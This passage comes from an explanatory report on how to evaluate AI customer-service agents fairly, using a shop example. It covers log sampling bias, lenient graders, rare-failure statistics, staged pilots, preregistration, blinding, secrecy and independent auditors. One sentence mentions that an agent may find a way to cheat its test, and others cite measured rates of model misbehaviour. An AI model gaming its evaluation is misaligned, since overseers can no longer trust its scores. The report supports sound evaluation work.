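The shop's own logs can leave out the hardest requests. Suppose an older bot answers the shop's messages, and half of the customers with hard requests give up on it and phone a human operator instead. Nobody logs those calls. Of the month's 100,000 requests, the log contains all 80,000 easy ones but only 10,000 of the 20,000 hard ones. The new agent would pass 76,000 of the easy requests and 5,000 of the hard ones in the log, or 90% of the 90,000 logged requests. A perfect random sample from this log gives the same score, on average, as the tilted test set at the start, and the shop approves an agent whose pass rate on all 100,000 requests is 86%.

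The random draw gives every logged request the same chance, but the missing 10,000 have no chance at all. The size of the bias is

share missing × (pass rate on logged requests − pass rate on missing requests),

which here is 10% × (90% − 50%) = 4 points. Neither a larger sample nor weighting can remove it.

However, if the shop at least knows how many requests are missing, it can use the formula to calculate a range for the agent's true pass rate. For example, it might learn from a phone bill that operators took 10,000 calls. The true pass rate would be 81% if the agent failed all of these requests and 91% if it passed them all. The shop can't be sure that the agent reaches 88%, so it should record a few hundred calls before deciding.

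Whether the gap matters depends on what happens after the release. If customers with hard requests keep phoning, the new agent will never receive those requests, and 90% is the right estimate for the ones it does get. But if the shop closes the phone line because the agent did so well, the agent will receive all of those hard requests too.

Test cases drawn from logs can also be too hard. Stoianov and colleagues took their 500 conversations from a log that held only conversations the old bot had failed to close.

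### Who and what the logs leave out

Most gaps in a log have innocent causes. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, business customers, programmers who reach the models through their own software, and any conversation with an attached file. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, and conversations with attachments were left out because of a technical limitation. The researchers say their estimates best represent the traffic that remained.

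The missing conversations may well differ from the rest. Someone who opens a temporary chat might be asking about something sensitive, and someone who attaches a contract probably has a harder task than someone who types a question. Similarly, if the shop's test software can't handle photos of damaged goods, the disputed refunds that depend on them are left out of the pool from which test cases are sampled.

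Privacy rules can change which cases stay in the test. If the shop removes names and order numbers before testing, the agent can't look up the order and will fail for a reason unrelated to its quality. Engineers would be right to discard such cases, but the test would then lose the conversations that involve a customer's account. Replacing each real order with an invented one of the same kind would keep these conversations in the test.

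The score also depends on when the conversations took place. Suppose hard requests make up 15% of the shop's conversations in July and 25% in January, when people return Christmas presents. A random sample from July would give the agent an expected score of 88.3%, just above the bar, and one from January 83.8%. An evaluator who can choose the month can therefore decide whether the agent passes, and "the most recent quiet month" is easy to justify. A full year's log would average out the seasons, but Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within the life of one model than between models. They now think that using only the newest conversations might have improved their forecasts, though this is uncertain because the models' instructions changed during the same period.

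A new product has no logs. The shop could use its operators' old tickets, or build an operational profile from estimates, but both describe how customers behave without the agent. People write differently to a machine that answers in seconds, and they bring new requests once they learn what it can do. Williams and colleagues had the easier task of replacing one chat model with a similar one, and they warn against assuming their results would hold if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

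### A random sample with a lenient grader

Random sampling equalises s in the covariance formula, but the grader still decides y. Suppose the shop's grader misses a quarter of the agent's failures. The agent fails 14% of conversations, so the grader would record failures in only 10.5% of them, and the expected score on a perfect random sample would be 89.5% instead of the true 86%.

Checking the forecast after release would not expose this mistake if the shop used the same grader again. The shop would find a pass rate of 89.5% among real customers too, so the forecast would look accurate. OpenAI's fifth step has this weakness. Frozen graders are right for checking whether the simulation matches real use, because changing the grader would spoil the comparison. But to check the grader itself, people still have to review a random sample of its verdicts, including passes.

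A builder's own model may also favour that builder's products when used as a judge. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four companies, including OpenAI, and acknowledge this risk. Switching to another judge reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs of models, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. Better evidence comes from a ranking produced with Petri, an auditing tool from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The two rankings had 11 models in common and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Any favouritism was probably too weak to change the order much, though it could still have raised OpenAI's scores.

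### Failures too rare to show up

Some failures are so rare that a random sample of ordinary size will contain none. If the agent fails in a certain way at a rate p, the chance that n random cases include no such failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

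| Random cases with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 333 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 |

If the shop tests 900 random conversations and the agent never pays a refund to the wrong person, the agent could still be making that mistake more than 300 times a month. The true number may be zero, but a sample of 900 is too small to distinguish the two. One failure among the 900 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/900, or 0.5%.

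Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic for their 100,000 WildChat conversations, which had a 95% chance of including at least one example of any misbehaviour with a true rate of 0.003%. Finding an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more data, because a reviewer may not recognise it from a single example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new kinds with a rate above roughly 0.003%, about seven times the limit the 3/n rule would give.

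Random sampling will probably miss much rarer disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and that it still needs testers who deliberately try to make the model fail.

### Testing risky cases more often

To look harder for rare failures without biasing the estimate, an evaluator can test risky cases more often and give them less weight. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of their method. As before, each case gets a weight of 1/s, where s is its inclusion probability. A task that the agent would fail enters the test with probability s and adds 1/s to the total when it does, so on average it adds s × 1/s = 1, the same as if every task were tested.

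Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's conversations involves someone trying to claim another customer's refund. That makes 100 attempts a month, and the agent would wrongly pay the refund in 40 of them. A random sample of 900 conversations would contain about one attempt and would have a 70% chance of containing no wrongly paid refund.

Now suppose the shop's software can flag conversations in which the customer's email address doesn't match the order. It flags 2,000 a month, including all 100 attempts. The shop tests 500 of the flagged conversations and 400 of the other 98,000.

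| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a month | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Test cases | 500 | 400 |
| Inclusion probability | 25% | 0.41% |
| Weight of each case | 4 | 245 |
| Refunds paid to the wrong person in the test | 10 | 0 |
| Estimated number in a month | 40 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 40 in 100,000, or 0.04%, which is correct. Without weights, 10 failures in 900 cases would give a rate of 1.1%, almost 28 times the true rate. The same weights correct the agent's overall pass rate.

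However, the estimate depends on how reliably the flag catches attempts. By the 3/n rule, finding no failures in 400 unflagged cases is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.75% in that group, or 735 more wrongly paid refunds a month. A single failure among those cases would have added 245 to the estimate. The shop therefore needs either good reasons to believe that nearly all attempts trigger the flag or many more cases from the unflagged group.

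Reweighting also limits what a builder can gain from choosing the proportions. If the engineers draw at random within each group, report the true inclusion probabilities and leave no group out, testing fewer hard conversations does not change the expected score. Testing very few makes the score less precise, which widens its error bar.

### Checking cases after approval

A company can also let an agent begin real work under close supervision and treat those cases as part of the test. Utah does this in a pilot that allows an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician has to approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews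 them afterwards on a daily basis. In the third, physicians review a weekly sample. The pilot ends in October 2027.

The state's account is stricter in some respects. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each early prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only if physicians have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the system has never missed a "hard stop", a rule that forces it to hand the patient to a human. The final stage requires monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. The two accounts also differ on how often physicians review cases in the later stages.

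This design avoids several of the problems with logs. The test includes every early patient, so nobody at Nolla chooses the cases, and the patients are the people who use the product. The system is allowed to treat only adults whose acne isn't severe, using creams and gels. The same limits apply in use, so they aren't favourable selection, as they would be if the company then sold the product to everyone.

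Nolla says that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases before the pilot. The first stage provides a comparable figure for patients the company didn't pick. But 100 patients are too few to measure the agreement rate precisely. A system with a true rate of 92% would have an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100, so the requirement for hundreds of cases is important. Even hundreds of cases can't rule out rare harms. If none of 500 patients suffered a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

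Later audits can find problems that the early cases missed. A 10% random sample will probably miss a single bad prescription, but if there are 20, it has an 88% chance of including at least one. Physicians also have to review every reported injury immediately, which adds the riskiest cases to the sample. The state would have to separate these cases from the random ones, or weight them, to calculate an agreement rate.

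The grader may still have a stake in the result. Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the physician team that oversees the pilot. Physicians may also agree with the system when it is wrong, because those who see its suggestion first may be inclined to accept it. The state says that outside auditors check the companies' figures, that companies can propose benchmarks but not approve them, and that under the agreements companies gain nothing by handing fewer patients to humans. There is also an incentive to hand over more patients, because a system that hands over every doubtful case will have a higher agreement rate on the cases it keeps.

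An older Utah pilot shows how the mix of cases can matter even when physicians check all of them. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Under its original agreement, it could move to the second stage after filling 250 prescriptions in total. Nearly all of these could have been for common, simple drugs, which would have allowed automatic renewals of other drugs that physicians had hardly checked. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, and it has removed two drugs from the list. The medical licensing board had pressed for closer supervision of the prescribing pilots, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter of concern about Doctronic in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) is the state's reply.

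There is little evidence yet on how well such staged approvals work. After about three months, the state's AI office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. But it also said that physicians were still authorising every renewal and that it was too early for firm conclusions.

The shop could run a similar pilot by having operators approve every refund at first, and later review a random sample of all conversations, including those the agent handed over. It would also need a rule for restoring full review, as in Utah, where a severe injury returns the system to full review by physicians. If the shop's rule applied whenever a weekly sample of 100 scored below 88%, an agent with a true pass rate of 90% would trigger it about one week in five, and managers would soon be tempted to ignore it. Pooling several weeks would cause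 fewer false alarms, but more customers would deal with a failing agent before the shop noticed.

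## Does it help to fix the plan in advance or hide the results?

A random draw from the logs stops the shop's engineers from picking the test cases, but they still decide which cases to exclude, how to grade the answers and when to stop testing. A builder that runs its own test can limit its influence on these decisions by writing down the plan beforehand, hiding the results from the people who review the cases, keeping the cases secret from the people who improve the agent, and making its staff think about how the agent might fail.

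### Registering the plan before the test

Preregistration means recording and dating the test plan and pass criteria before anyone sees a result. Engineers then decide in advance which cases to include, how strict the grader should be and what counts as a pass, rather than changing these once they know the score.

The most striking evidence comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart disease drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A public registry of trials opened in 2000, and researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them but none of the earlier ones.

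| Result for the main outcome | 30 trials published before 2000 | 25 trials published from 2000 on |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

A heart trial measures many things, and researchers who haven't committed to a main outcome can highlight whichever one improved. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, a heart-related measure other than the main outcome improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported a benefit, almost the same share as before 2000.

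However, other things changed around the same time. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Ordinary care for heart patients also improved, which left new treatments less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that a change in comparison groups explained the trend, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. But they say their data can't show that registration caused the drop.

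Another reason for doubt is that funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000. Researchers could only have registered them after work had started, though probably before they knew the results.

Evidence from acupuncture research is less encouraging. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* compared 169 trials and found significant results in 53% of those registered and 56% of the others. Researchers had named a main outcome in all 169, so the comparison leaves out the trials in which they had the most freedom. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* looked at 312 registered trials in journals on digestive and liver disease and found that researchers had registered 63 (20%) retrospectively. Registration probably makes it harder to switch outcomes, but the fall from 57% to 8% is too large to credit to registration alone.

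### What an agent's plan has to fix

Researchers who test AI systems have even more freedom, because another attempt costs only cents. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The versions differed in the model, the wording, the treatment of outliers and other choices. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the opposite effect.

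Vaccaro's template for registering such experiments asks for the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on retries, the grader's instructions and the rules for excluding answers. A plan for the shop would also have to fix the choice of cases and the bar:

| Decision | What the shop's plan might say |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every request that customers send in June, by chat, email or phone |
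| Sampling rule | A computer draws 900 requests at random on 1 July |
| Exclusions | Reviewers remove a case only if its order record is missing, and report how many they removed |
| Grader | The attached instructions and model version, with a hand check of 60 random passes and 60 random failures |
| Attempts | One per case, with a rerun only if the server log shows an outage |
| Bar | 88% of the remaining cases, in a single test of the agent version named here |

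Some AI evaluators already fix their plans in advance. Researchers locked their predictions, pass criteria, prompts and scoring scripts before collecting any data for *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). Their software stopped the test if a company's server returned a model version other than the one they had specified. If they later find a flaw in a criterion, they leave the registered file unchanged. OpenAI likewise fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting on AI evaluations, includes questions about whether the developers published a plan before building the test and whether the plan gave rules for selecting and excluding tasks.

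### Registering a biased plan

A builder can register a biased plan and follow it exactly. Suppose the shop's plan makes each hard request half as likely to be chosen as an easy one. The agent's expected score is still 90%, above the passing score. Registration would stop the engineers from testing again after a failure, but the test set would still have too few hard requests.

Fixing the plan in advance makes some biases easier to spot. A buyer who reads in the plan that the test excludes conversations of more than ten messages can object before the test is run. Boulesteix (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, recommends choosing datasets by written criteria that match the intended use, then reporting every result. But if the plan describes the test set only as "a representative set chosen by the product team", the buyer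 has nothing to check.

The engineers could also try many plans in private and register the one that the agent passes. Vaccaro's template therefore includes questions about how many versions the researchers tried beforehand and whether early results shaped the plan. People can still lie, but they have to do so in writing. Without these questions, they could register a favourable plan and never state anything false.

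A stronger remedy is to commit to a test on something that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses the problem of researchers who use a language model to label data and keep changing the prompt until the labels support their claim. Under its protocol, a researcher registers the whole procedure and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

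The researchers tried 11 setups on models from four companies. In one task, the models read food diaries for two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The correct answers were split about evenly between the two days, so a setup counted as misleading if it led a model to choose the second day at least 53% of the time. Of 44 misleading results, 32 (73%) disappeared with the next model. In a second task, 17 of 23 disappeared. The researchers then registered their own experiment and waited for a new model, on which 6 of 7 misleading results disappeared.

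The 73% is close to what luck alone would produce. Each setup judged 100 pairs of days, and a coin tossed 100 times gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. If the misleading results had come only from luck, roughly 69% of them would have disappeared on any independent second attempt. The protocol may therefore have removed mostly lucky results, which is still useful.

The shop wants to approve its current model, so it can't wait for the next one, but it can test this one on requests that customers haven't made yet. If it registers the plan in May and draws the test cases in July from June's requests, nobody can have adjusted the plan to suit those cases. A rule that leaves out hard requests would still favour the agent, because some of June's requests will be hard too.

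### Blinding the people who grade

Blinding protects grading and the review of cases by hiding information that would show whom a decision favours. In drug trials, for example, a blinded assessor decides whether a wound has healed without knowing which treatment the patient received.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, usually in the same patients. Most of the outcomes, such as the severity of chest pain, required judgement.

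| Treatment failures counted | Blinded assessors | Unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who got the new treatment | 649 | 421 | 35% fewer |
| Control group | 686 | 563 | 18% fewer |

The unblinded assessors were more lenient towards everyone, but especially towards patients on the new treatment. Medical researchers often express a treatment's effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower ratio favours the treatment. The unblinded odds ratios were 36% too low on average, with a 95% interval from 4% to 57%. A true odds ratio of 0.8 would typically have appeared as 0.51.

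In a trial, leniency towards the control group cancels part of the error caused by leniency towards the treated group. The shop's test has no control group, so all of the grader's leniency would raise the agent's score. If the grader recorded 35% fewer failures, the score would rise from 86% to almost 91%.

Such a bias is hard to notice because changing the verdicts on a median of 3% of patients was enough to remove it. In the shop's test of 100 cases, three wrong verdicts in the agent's favour would raise its score from 86% to 89%, above the approval threshold.

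The average effect of blinding is uncertain, and the effect varied widely between individual trials. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled 83 trials in which blinded and unblinded results could be compared within the same trial, and found that unblinded odds ratios were 14% too favourable. Comparisons between different trials often show a smaller effect. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no effect when objective and subjective outcomes are combined. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020) also found no average difference, but it warns that blinded and unblinded trials may differ in other ways, and still recommends blinding.

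These results fit together if blinding matters mainly where people use judgement. A program that checks whether the shop paid $60 or $160 doesn't need to be blinded, but a person who rates the agent's empathy shouldn't know whose answer they are reading.

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names from its voters for this reason, but a voter could ask a model who trained it, as Singh and colleagues did. Hiding the names also doesn't stop companies from testing many versions and releasing the best.

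### How physicists hide the answer from themselves

*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how physicists look for errors when a result disagrees with accepted theory and stop looking once it agrees, much as engineers review only an agent's failures. To prevent this, some use blind analysis, in which they finish the analysis before they can see the answer.

Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early example from a 1933 paper. Frank Dunnington wanted to measure the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass, and to calculate it he needed to know an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to choose an arbitrary angle near 340 degrees, and didn't measure it accurately until he had finished the analysis. Until then, he couldn't tell whether a correction moved his result towards the expected value.

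Modern experiments use software for this. The KTeV experiment's program showed the physicists

hidden result = ±(true result) + C,

where the program chose the sign and the constant C at random. The physicists could see whether a change in the analysis mattered, but not whether it brought them closer to the answer they expected. In searches for rare events, physicists instead hide all the data from the region where a signal would appear, and fix their selection rules using the rest. At the BABAR experiment, colleagues often reviewed an analysis, and asked for changes, before anyone saw the answer.

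The evidence that blind analysis improves physics is mostly circumstantial. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis to a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks, and the group published no further results on them. Roodman points to a set of particle lifetime measurements that agree suspiciously well. Chance would produce such close agreement only 1.5% of the time. In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other fields to adopt the method (Stanford News, 2015).

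### Reviewing test cases without seeing the results

Blind analysis requires at least two people, as *Flexible Yet Fair*, an article on its use in psychology, explains. One manages the data and hides the results, and the other decides how to analyse them. The shop could divide the work like this:

1. A data manager runs the agent on every case and locks away its answers.
2. Reviewers read each customer's request, the order record and the expected outcome. They remove faulty cases without knowing what the agent did.
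3. Reviewers then check the grader on a mixture of answers from the new agent, the old bot and human operators, without names or the grader's verdicts. They correct its rules and apply them to every case.
4. The data manager reveals which agent passed which cases and calculates the score.

The reviewers will then remove faulty passes as readily as faulty failures.

Hiding the results reduces the reviewers' influence but doesn't eliminate it, because someone who knows the agent can guess which cases it will fail. Suppose the reviewers want to remove four cases from a set of 100, of which the agent passed 86. If they can see the results, they can remove four failures and raise the score to 86 out of 96, or 89.6%. If they can't, the best they can do is remove four hard cases. The agent will have passed about two of those, so the expected score is 84 out of 96, or 87.5%. Hiding the results therefore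 cuts the gain from 3.6 points to 1.5, which leaves the agent just below the bar.

Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that blind analysis has serious drawbacks and that physicists may not have the problem it is meant to solve. Hiding the data can also hide faults and surprises. He cites a team looking for a rare particle decay that concentrated on reducing background noise and missed a signal it could have seen on the first day. KTeV itself had to reveal the hidden sign early to study its sources of error properly.

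This objection applies to agents too. Engineers who never read the agent's answers won't notice that the simulated payment system is broken or that the agent has found a way to cheat. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes a compromise in which physicists openly examine a small part of the data, use it to set up the analysis and leave it out of the final result. The shop could draw 1,000 conversations, use 100 to find faults in the test and calculate the score from the other 900.

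Golub also quotes supporters of blind analysis who concede that it may not work when people sort events one by one. That is less of a problem for the shop, because a reviewer can judge whether a customer's request is valid without reading the agent's reply.

Sometimes a fault becomes obvious only after the results are revealed. Physicists have an unwritten rule against changing anything at that point unless it would be foolish not to, for example if every sign of dark matter had appeared at midnight on the same day of the month. If all the agent's failures happened during one hour when the test server was down, the shop should rerun those cases and report both scores.

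### Keeping the test cases secret

If the test set is hidden, engineers can't train the agent on the cases or write an instruction for one particular lost parcel between the time the cases are chosen and the time the test is run. The results of some families of models on the newly written school mathematics problems show that this matters in practice.

Keeping the cases secret stops memorised answers from inflating y, the record of what the agent passes in the covariance formula, but it doesn't change s, each task's probability of being included. If a manager at the shop fills a locked file with easy requests, the agent will score 90% whether or not the engineers have seen them. Secrecy can also make this harder to discover, because buyers can't inspect the cases. The shop could reduce this problem by publishing the sampling rule and the share of each kind of request, and by releasing the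 cases once it stops using them.

Secrecy also doesn't stop the engineers from submitting ten versions of the agent and keeping the one with the best score, whose lead will be partly due to luck.

### A simulation of private test sets

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated what happens when a whole market moves from public to private benchmarks. Six simulated AI companies competed for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, each representing a month. Language models played the companies, their funders and a regulator, while customers followed fixed rules. The companies could improve six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. The 13 benchmarks gave these abilities different weights.

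The researchers then measured the gap between a company's score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of customers whose needs resembled what the benchmark measured. When all the benchmarks became private, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13. It widened in all ten runs on the other three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions.

The reason is that the private versions weighted the abilities differently from the public ones. If c is a company's list of abilities and w is a benchmark's list of weights, the change in score is

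c · (w_private − w_public).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. A public medical benchmark that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning gives it 60.5. If the private version weights the two equally, the score rises to 65, even though neither the product nor customer satisfaction has improved. The clinical benchmark in the simulation went wrong in this way. When the private versions kept the public weights, each gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, with no consistent pattern.

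The simulation therefore illustrates well why secrecy and a fair mix of cases are separate problems, but it is weak evidence about real tests. Its result largely follows from the weights the researchers chose. They also represented memorisation as a change in weights, so the simulation can't show how much secrecy reduces memorisation. On four of the 13 benchmarks, counting only the customers who care most about safety would change whether the gap shrinks or widens. The simulated market is based on public leaderboards, and the researchers say it is unclear whether their result applies to businesses that run their own trials before buying, as the shop does.

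### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

The last safeguard is to have people write down the weaknesses in their own case. It is meant to change how they judge, and it would help most at the beginning, when the engineers decide what the test should cover. Babcock and colleagues tested it in 1997 with the motorcycle lawsuit from their earlier experiments. They had 98 business students negotiate in pairs, with results that counted towards their grades. After the students had learned their side and read the evidence, half of the pairs read a short note about how people in a dispute often overlook such weaknesses, with instructions to list their own.

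| | No note (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The reduction in bias is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .02). But the margin of error on the smaller gap is about $12,000, so a substantial bias could have remained, and Babcock and colleagues go too far in concluding that it disappeared.

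In the researchers' earlier work, warnings alone changed neither the bias nor the number of settlements. The note also contained a warning, so the writing probably made the difference, though the researchers didn't compare the two methods in one experiment. In another study they cite, people became less overconfident when they had to list arguments against their own predictions.

Before anyone registers the plan, each engineer at the shop could write down the kinds of request that the agent is likely to get wrong. An engineer who remembers that the agent struggles with refunds on gifts is then less likely to leave them out when defining the scope. None of these experiments involved choosing test cases, so it is uncertain how well this would work. Most of the agent benchmarks that Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed came with no acknowledgement of their weaknesses, which suggests that AI evaluators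 rarely do anything similar in public.

The method depends on people who are willing to be fair and who know where the agent fails. An engineer determined to get a pass can choose to list only trivial weaknesses, and nobody can list a weakness they haven't discovered. The method could also make the test too hard if the engineers added ten cases for every listed weakness. They should use the list to check that the plan covers every kind of request, and let the random draw decide how many of each kind to include.

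## Does it help to give the test to an outsider?

Registration and blinding leave the builder's own staff in charge of the test. The shop could instead ask an outside firm to test the agent, but outside firms are rarely fully independent. Someone has to choose the firm, pay it, select the test cases, and decide which records it may see and whether to publish the result. If the agent's vendor does all of this, the shop learns little from the fact that another company ran the test.

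The best evidence on taking such powers away from the party under test comes from factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

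The regulator recertifies auditors every two years and can bar those who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but the measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the regulator that covered 473 factories. They randomly put about half of them under a new arrangement with four parts:

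- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonus.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

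Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the factories that were under the old arrangement. The auditors of those factories had no warning that this might happen. The table combines the researchers' estimates for all pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the re-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
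| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new arrangement removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old one, auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For dust and soot in boiler smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Under the new arrangement, the figures were 39% and 14%, so some false reporting continued.

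About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new arrangement than in the comparison group, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

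The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed what factories did only where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. A vendor would likewise have little reason to improve its agent after an honest test if the shop bought the agent anyway.

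### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show whether this helps, because every factory in the treatment group got all four parts of the package. Testing every combination of the parts would have taken 16 groups of about 30 factories each, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small even to test each part separately.

They also expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can keep the difference or pass some of it back to the factory. Re-checks alone do little if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. And if the regulator assigns auditors at random but they earn less than the measurements cost, they still have a reason to invent them. If that is right, there may be no general answer to how much each part contributed.

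Nine audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at factories under the new arrangement than at factories under the old one. This suggests that the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The bonus probably helped too. When it began, reported pollution at the treatment factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But this comparison wasn't randomised, and the researchers had explained the bonus by showing each auditor how accurate their first-year readings had been. Auditors who saw that someone was scoring them might have become more careful even without the money.

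Auditors who had recently been re-checked became more accurate at factories under the old arrangement, where their pay and clients hadn't changed. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that the prospect of a second measurement matters by itself. A re-check is also the easiest of the four parts for a buyer to copy. The shop could have its own operators regrade a random fifth of the outside firm's verdicts.

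### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate. An auditor who writes down a number without taking a sample knows the report is false, and money and monitoring can change that behaviour. The engineers who sincerely think a difficult conversation is untypical aren't deliberately misreporting, and the agents in the earlier valuation experiments favoured their clients even on a fixed fee. We shouldn't expect an 80% reduction in that kind of bias.

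The reform also mainly changed how auditors reported what they measured. In the covariance formula, it corrected y, the verdict on each case, but did little about s, the chance that a case enters the test. The regulations already fixed which pollutants to measure. Under both arrangements, factories knew the dates of audit visits in advance, so they could run their filters on those days. About three in ten factories submitted no audit at all in a given year, and the pollution survey suggests that these included especially dirty factories in the comparison group. An honest firm testing AI agents would face the same problem, because it can't find the hard requests that a vendor leaves out of its sample.

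### Shopping for a lenient tester

If the party under test chooses the tester, it can look for one who is likely to be lenient. Car emissions tests provide good evidence because millions of drivers need to pass the same test. Hubbard (2002), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that drivers in California were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests in New York State and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

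Neither study was an experiment, and areas with many garages may differ in other ways. But competition can encourage leniency without a bribe or even a conversation, because lenient garages keep customers that strict ones would lose.

Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

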